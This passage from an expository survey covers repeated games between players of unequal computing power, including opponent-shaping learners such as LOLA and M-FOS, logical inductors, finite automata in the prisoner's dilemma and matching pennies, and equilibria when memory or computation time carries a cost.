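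The danger is clearest in Chicken, where Lu and colleagues deducted 100 points for a crash. Two LOLA players averaged about −86, because each kept heading straight to make the other swerve. M-FOS avoided most crashes with LOLA by giving way, and averaged −0.94 to LOLA's 0.87. LOLA commits itself after its first learning step, before M-FOS can influence it, so looking further ahead helped M-FOS little. When Lu and colleagues let M-FOS choose its opening strategy as well, it averaged 0.5 and LOLA −1.5.

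Two copies of M-FOS reached mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma only when Lu and colleagues first trained each copy against naive learners, then gradually replaced those learners with other copies of M-FOS. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) reports reruns in which cooperation was harder to reproduce than exploitation. In the Coin Game, M-FOS exploited naive learners in two of three runs, but two copies of M-FOS reached three quarters of their published score in only one of three. The reruns did reproduce the prisoner's dilemma scores for pairs of naive learners and pairs of LOLA players.

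Later work aims more at cooperation that resists exploitation. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) simplified shaping to a rule based on "advantages". An action's advantage is how much better it is than the player's average in the same situation. If the game has gone better than expected for the player, it becomes more likely to choose actions that benefit its opponent, and if worse, less likely. This is a form of reciprocity, and Duque and colleagues prove that earlier shaping methods implicitly do the same thing.

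Researchers have started to use these methods with language models. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning drove models towards defection in every social dilemma it covers, and uses Advantage Alignment to train models to cooperate without being easy to exploit. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) applies shaping to language models and notes that M-FOS is hard to scale because it consists of two separate agents. Better training could make a model harder to exploit without giving it a computing advantage. To measure a computing advantage, an experiment would have to give two models the same instructions and training and vary only their ability.

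### Logical inductors of similar strength

A logical inductor is an idealised reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it has time to prove or disprove them. These statements can be about a program's output, so an inductor can predict another player's moves even if those moves come from a long calculation. Its predictions improve over time, and more computation before each round makes it stronger.

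The forum post *Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)* considers inductors that play the same game repeatedly. Each one chooses the move with the highest expected payoff, except that it occasionally tries other moves at random. The share of rounds spent on these trials shrinks towards zero.

If the inductors are of similar strength, their play approaches a correlated equilibrium of the single-round game. In such an equilibrium, the players act as if a mediator had picked a combination of moves at random and privately told each player its own part, and none of them can gain by disobeying. In Chicken, for example, the mediator could toss a coin to decide who goes straight and who swerves. The post suggests, without proof, that two inductors could reach a similar result by taking turns, with one going straight on even days and the other on odd days.

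The proof adapts a 1997 argument about players who make well-calibrated predictions. Over time, in the rounds where an inductor gave its opponent, say, a 70% chance of choosing heads, the opponent will have chosen heads about 70% of the time. The inductor's move in those rounds was the best reply to its prediction, so it was also the best reply to how often the opponent actually chose heads. This still holds after combining all the rounds in which the inductor made the same move, so each of its moves was a best reply on average, as a correlated equilibrium requires.

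This argument assumes what the post calls "no subjective dependencies": in the long run, an inductor's prediction of its opponent's move does not depend on which move the inductor makes. That is reasonable if neither player can foresee the other's move, but it fails if one is much stronger.

### A much stronger inductor

The post illustrates the failure with a version of matching pennies. The weaker inductor wants the choices to differ and the stronger one wants them to match. The stronger one can work out which move the weaker one will value most, but it can't foresee the random trials. The weaker inductor gets 1 if the choices differ, 0 if both choose tails, and a small payoff, say 0.1, if both choose heads.

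Whenever the weaker inductor plans to choose tails, the stronger one predicts this and chooses tails too. The weaker inductor gets 0 from planned tails and 0.1 from planned heads, so it settles on heads. When a random trial makes it choose tails, the stronger inductor still expects heads, and the weaker one gets 1.

These successes make tails look attractive, so the weaker inductor sometimes plans to choose it and gets 0. The two effects balance at about nine planned tails for every tails from a trial, because tails then averages 0.1, the same as heads. Trials are vanishingly rare, and ten times as many rounds are still a vanishing share of the game, so both inductors choose heads in almost every round.

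This outcome is neither a Nash equilibrium nor a correlated equilibrium of a single round. If the stronger inductor chose heads whatever the weaker one did, the weaker one could get 1 instead of 0.1 by choosing tails. In the Nash equilibrium, both players choose at random with odds close to 50–50, and the weaker one averages about 0.53. It loses most of this because it always chooses the move it values most, which the stronger inductor can predict.

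The post's example is not a prisoner's dilemma, and its result doesn't carry over directly. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the only correlated equilibrium is mutual defection, because a player would always gain by disobeying the mediator's instruction to cooperate. The theorem therefore implies that inductors of similar strength will eventually defect in almost every round.

A much stronger inductor could get a different result by basing its move on the move it foresees. Suppose it defects whenever it foresees a defection and cooperates 40% of the time when it foresees cooperation. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the weaker inductor averages 1.2 from cooperating and 1 from a planned defection. Defections from random trials average 2.6, but planned defections again pull the average for defecting down to 1.2, this time with seven planned defections for every trial. The weaker inductor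 therefore cooperates in almost every round, and the stronger one averages 4.2.

The points are divided as they were with the ten-state automaton, but here the stronger player gets the larger share. The stronger player relies on predicting its opponent's current move, whereas the automaton only reacts to past moves. If the weaker inductor used true coin tosses to decide when to defect, the stronger one couldn't predict those defections, and each defection would earn the weaker one an average of 2.6 points instead of 1.2.

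## When cooperation between unequal players is stable

The arrangement between the two inductors lasts only as long as the weaker one doesn't randomize. A Nash equilibrium is more secure, because neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. Mutual cooperation between patient players can be an equilibrium no matter how unequal their computing power is.

### Why tit for tat depends on patience

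Suppose the weaker player uses tit for tat and the stronger player knows the weaker player's whole program. Whatever the stronger player does, its moves consist of cooperation interrupted by runs of defection. The first defection in a run earns 2 points more than mutual cooperation would, and each further defection earns 2 points less. The cooperative move that ends the run earns 3 points less, because the weaker player is still retaliating.

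| Length of the run | Total gain, counted from its first round | Discount factor at which it stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 − 3δ | 2/3 |
| 2 | 2 − 2δ − 3δ² | 0.55 |
| 3 | 2 − 2δ − 2δ² − 3δ³ | 0.52 |
| Endless | 2 − 2δ − 2δ² − 2δ³ − … | 1/2 |

A stronger player with a discount factor of at least 2/3 therefore can't gain from defecting against tit for tat for any number of rounds in a row. Combining such runs doesn't help either, because a single cooperative move returns tit for tat to its friendly state, so each run starts afresh. Against grim, only an endless run of defections matters, so a discount factor of 1/2 is enough to remove any gain.

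These runs cover every possible strategy, so more computing power gives the stronger player no further options. Tit for tat has no coin tosses to predict and no weakness that a long search could find, so its player would lose nothing by publishing the program before the game.

The stronger player has to retaliate too, since the weaker player would defect against an unconditional cooperator. If both use tit for tat, cooperation is stable when each player's discount factor is at least 2/3.

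### How large an advantage has to be

Other arrangements can also be stable, including very unequal ones. A player accepts a bad arrangement only if leaving it would be worse, so the range of stable arrangements depends on how far each player can lower the other's score. Zero-sum games are the best setting for studying this, because a player's only aim in them is to lower the other's score.

*Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Ben-Porath, 1991; journal version 1993) studies zero-sum games in which the weaker player's automaton has *n* states and the stronger player's has more. Each player may choose its automaton at random before the game, but the automaton itself uses no randomness. If the size of the stronger player's automaton grows only as a fixed power of *n*, its advantage shrinks to zero as *n* grows. If that automaton is exponentially larger, the stronger player can hold the weaker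 one to what it could guarantee itself without randomising, which in matching pennies means losing every round.

In matching pennies, the weaker player can defend itself by tossing a coin *n* times before the game and building an automaton that repeats the resulting sequence forever. Suppose *n* is 1,000 and the stronger player has a million states. To win 0.2 points a round, the stronger player must match 60% of the moves. From any one starting state, its chance of matching at least 600 of 1,000 random moves is at most about two in a billion. It has a million possible starting states, so the chance that at least one of them does this well is at most 0.2%.

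The sequence then repeats, but the stronger player's automaton can store what it has learned only in its current state, and a million states are far too few to distinguish 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. With unlimited memory, the stronger player could learn the sequence's 1,000 random bits in one cycle and win every later round.

An automaton exponentially larger than its opponent can win by trial and error. It plays the moves that would beat the first automaton on a list of possible opponents, and whenever this fails, it moves on to the next. Against ten-state opponents in matching pennies, Ben-Porath's method may need up to 10²⁵ states.

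In *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*, Makarov (2020) found a much smaller winner. A player designed to win every round only has to predict how its opponent moves while losing, and many different automata move the same way while losing. Fewer than a billion states are enough to beat every ten-state automaton in all but a finite number of rounds, and at least 990 are necessary. For larger *n*, the winner needs about 2ⁿ states, and 2ⁿ times a polynomial is enough.

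The advantage begins below this size. Neyman and Spencer (2008) showed in *Complexity and Effective Prediction* that the stronger player already wins nearly every round with about 1.999ⁿ states. They left open how much it can win with a much smaller exponential advantage, such as 1.5ⁿ states.

### What the threshold changes

In games that aren't zero-sum, these results determine the lowest payoff each player could accept in equilibrium. Ben-Porath showed that in two-player games the folk theorem still holds when one player's automaton is polynomially larger than the other's. As both automata grow, the set of equilibrium payoffs approaches the set of all payoff pairs that the players can jointly achieve and that give each player at least what it can guarantee by randomising.

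Neyman and Spencer give the corresponding result for an exponential advantage. The weaker player's floor falls to the payoff it can guarantee without randomising, and the stronger player's floor rises to the payoff it can guarantee if it sees each of its opponent's moves in advance.

For example, suppose two players want to meet but prefer different places. Each gets 2 points for meeting at its own favourite place, 1 for meeting at the other's and nothing if they miss each other. The lowest payoffs in this and two other games are:

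| Game | Weaker player, polynomial gap | Weaker player, exponential gap | Stronger player, polynomial gap | Stronger player, exponential gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Meeting game | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the meeting game, an exponential advantage can leave the weaker player with a worse deal, because the stronger player could threaten to predict the weaker player's moves and avoid it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the weaker player keeps its security level of 1, because it can guarantee that payoff without randomness. The stronger player can't guarantee itself more than 1 even with perfect prediction, because its opponent may always defect. An exponential advantage therefore doesn't change the range of stable deals in the prisoner's dilemma.

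### Games of known length

A computing advantage has a small, definite value if the players know how many rounds they will play. Reasoning backwards from the last round rules out cooperation between players with unlimited computing power, but *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* showed that limiting the complexity of the players' automata can restore it.

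Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds, without discounting, and the weaker player uses tit for tat. The stronger player would like to cooperate 999 times and then defect. While both cooperate, its automaton receives the same input every round, so if it returned to an earlier state, it would repeat the same cooperative moves for the rest of the game. It therefore needs 1,000 different states to cooperate until the last round and then defect.

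A smaller automaton could defect partway through and then use the same states for a second count. The first defection loses 1 point overall and the last gains 2, for a net gain of 1 point, but this takes at least 500 states. With three counts, the two earlier defections would cancel the gain from the last. If both players are limited to fewer than 500 states, two players using tit for tat are in equilibrium, even if one has 400 states and the other has ten.

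A stronger player with 1,000 states can cooperate until the last round and then defect. It averages 3.002 points a round, and the weaker player averages 2.997. This meets the definition of exploitation, though the weaker player loses only 3 points in the whole game.

This outcome can also be an equilibrium. If the stronger player uses tit for tat until the last round, a weaker player with ten states has no better reply than tit for tat, because it can't delay its first defection until the end. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) describes a similar equilibrium in which using memory lowers only one player's payoff.

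The weaker player might not benefit from also being able to count, because both players could then act on the backward reasoning. If both automata are large enough to carry out every strategy for the game, the only equilibrium outcome is that both players always defect and get 1 point each per round.

Cooperation can survive between much larger automata, however. As Neyman states the 1985 result, for any whole number *k*, if the number of rounds *T* is large enough and both automata have between *T*¹ᐟᵏ and *T*ᵏ states, some equilibrium gives each player an average payoff within 1/*k* of the payoff from mutual cooperation. Many of these automata have enough states to count to *T*, but the players can agree on a pattern of play so complicated that following it leaves too few states for counting. Halpern objects that such complicated strategies don't explain why people cooperate.

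Neyman's later paper, *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (1998), shows that cooperation is possible in a long enough prisoner's dilemma if at least one of the two automata is less than exponentially large in the number of rounds. A weaker player with limited memory can therefore cooperate with an opponent that has any number of states, and cooperation disappears only when both automata are exponentially large.

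### When memory has a price

Halpern offers a simpler explanation for cooperation in games of known length. Defecting in the last round gains 2 points, but in a 1,000-round game with a discount factor of 0.99, that gain is worth less than 0.0001 points at the start. If a player loses more than that by keeping track of the round number, tit for tat is the better choice. *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) uses the same example.

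This explanation assumes that players incur no penalty for the memory tit for tat needs. If each memory state carries a penalty, a player facing tit for tat can do better by dropping its own hostile state, which it never uses, and cooperating unconditionally. Its opponent can then defect without being punished.

*Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs* (Muhammad and Joseph, 2026) studies this problem in the endless game. Each player's score is its long-run average payoff minus a fixed amount for each state of its automaton. In every equilibrium, the two automata have the same number of states, because a best reply to an *n*-state automaton never needs more than *n* states. A stronger player therefore won't keep more states than its opponent if each one lowers its score. It might still need extra computing power to find that reply, and Ben-Porath also distinguishes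 the work of choosing a strategy from the work of carrying it out.

Mutual cooperation can still be an equilibrium if the players use their punishment states at the start. For example, each automaton might defect twice and then cooperate, restarting this sequence after any unexpected move. In the long run both players average 3 points a round, and three states count against each of them.

A player could save the price of two states by always defecting. It would then get 1, 1 and 5 points in every three rounds, for an average of 7/3. If each state costs λ points a round, cooperating is at least as good when

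3 − 3λ ≥ 7/3 − λ,

which means that λ can be at most 1/3. Muhammad and Joseph proved that no other pair of automata sustains mutual cooperation at a higher price.

This equilibrium assumes that players can't replace their automata during the game. Once they are cooperating, each could save money by dropping the two opening states, but then couldn't punish a defection. If players can replace their automata, mutual cooperation isn't stable at any positive price.

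The players can instead take turns defecting, for an average of 2.5 points each a round. Each player needs two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting, and uses both in every cycle. Neither gains by dropping a state unless the deduction for keeping it is more than 1 point a round. Deducting points for memory can therefore favour a less profitable form of cooperation over one that depends on unused threats.

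### When computing takes time

A faster player may have an advantage even when memory use isn't penalized. In *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time*, Fortnow and Santhanam (2009) multiply a player's payoff by (1 − ε)ᵗ if the player takes *t* computation steps to choose its move. The discount rate ε can differ between players.

Suppose each player's payoff halves with every second it spends computing, and one player's computer performs a million steps a second while the other's performs a trillion. Then ε is roughly one in a million for the first player and one in a trillion for the second. In this model, a faster computer has the same effect as greater patience.

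A simple game shows how the faster player can win. Each player writes down a whole number, and the one with the larger number gets 100 points. If writing time doesn't reduce payoffs, there is no equilibrium, because a player can always choose a larger number. If it does and the computers are equally fast, both players spend so long writing that they end up with almost nothing. But the faster player in the example could write a number with a billion digits and lose less than 0.1% of its payoff, while the slower player would lose practically everything by writing that many.

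In Fortnow and Santhanam's factoring game, Alice chooses a whole number and Bob tries to find its prime factors. The winner gets 2 points and the loser 1, before the deduction for time. Suppose Bob has the faster computer. Alice can produce a random number with about 50,000 binary digits and lose only about 3% of the payoff. Bob can get 1 point by giving up immediately. Factoring is worthwhile for him only if it takes less than a second, or a trillion steps, because after that the 2 points for winning are worth less than 1.

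If factoring is hard enough, Bob's best choice is to give up, so Alice wins even though her computer is a million times slower. If factoring takes only polynomial time and Bob's advantage is large enough, Bob wins in every equilibrium. The exact results describe what happens as both computers become ever faster.

Even if factoring is hard, there is a second equilibrium in which Alice chooses an easy number and Bob factors it. Fortnow and Santhanam argue that Alice would choose the more profitable equilibrium because she moves first. They also consider letting Bob use a program with a built-in table of factors. Bob could then win even if factoring were hard, but the program would have to be exponentially large.

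These results depend on moves that take a long time to work out or write down. One round of the prisoner's dilemma has only two moves, cooperation and defection. Fortnow and Santhanam prove that every equilibrium of a finite game like this remains an equilibrium, with the same payoffs, as the penalty for computing time shrinks to zero. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium of the single round, and the faster player gets no more from it than the slower one.

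### Many stable deals

By the folk theorem, patient players in the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma can sustain any deal that gives each of them more than 1 point a round. In Muhammad and Joseph's version, which assumes that extra states don't reduce a player's payoff, each automaton has one state for every move in the agreed sequence and one for permanent punishment.

For example, a deal that gives one player 4.2 points and the other 1.2 can repeat every five rounds and needs only six states per player. Either the stronger or the weaker player could get the 4.2 points. *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* (2010) finds a similarly wide range of stable deals when using more memory slightly lowers a player's score, if players may choose their automata at random.

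Unequal deals require different amounts of patience from the two players. The next table gives the lowest discount factors at which neither player gains by breaking the deal, if the punishment is permanent defection. One player cooperates in every round, and the first column lists the other's moves.

| Favoured player's repeated moves | Favoured player's average | Other player's average | Patience needed by the favoured player | Patience needed by the other player |
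|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cooperate, defect | 4 | 1.5 | 0.37 | 0.84 |
| Cooperate twice, defect three times | 4.2 | 1.2 | 0.42 | 0.95 |

The player with the smaller share needs more patience because it must give up an immediate 5 points for modest future payoffs. A player with a discount factor of 0.9 would accept the second deal but break the third. Patience can therefore make a player willing to accept less, whereas in the factoring game it gives Bob more time to win.

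Commitment can determine which deal the players reach, as when Alice moves first in the factoring game or when a weaker player blackmails a stronger one that will learn the weaker player's strategy and play the best reply. Computing power alone doesn't determine the deal or make a player's demands more believable.

The models also assume that the players know each other's resources. Fortnow and Santhanam give each program both players' time costs, and Ben-Porath and Neyman make the limits on both automata part of the rules. A player that misjudges these limits can lower its own payoff. Suppose the stronger player in the 1,000-round game wrongly believes that its opponent can count and will defect in the last round. It then defects in rounds 999 and 1,000, and averages 3 instead of 3.002. If it expects both players to reason back to the first round, it defects from the start, and both average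 about 1.
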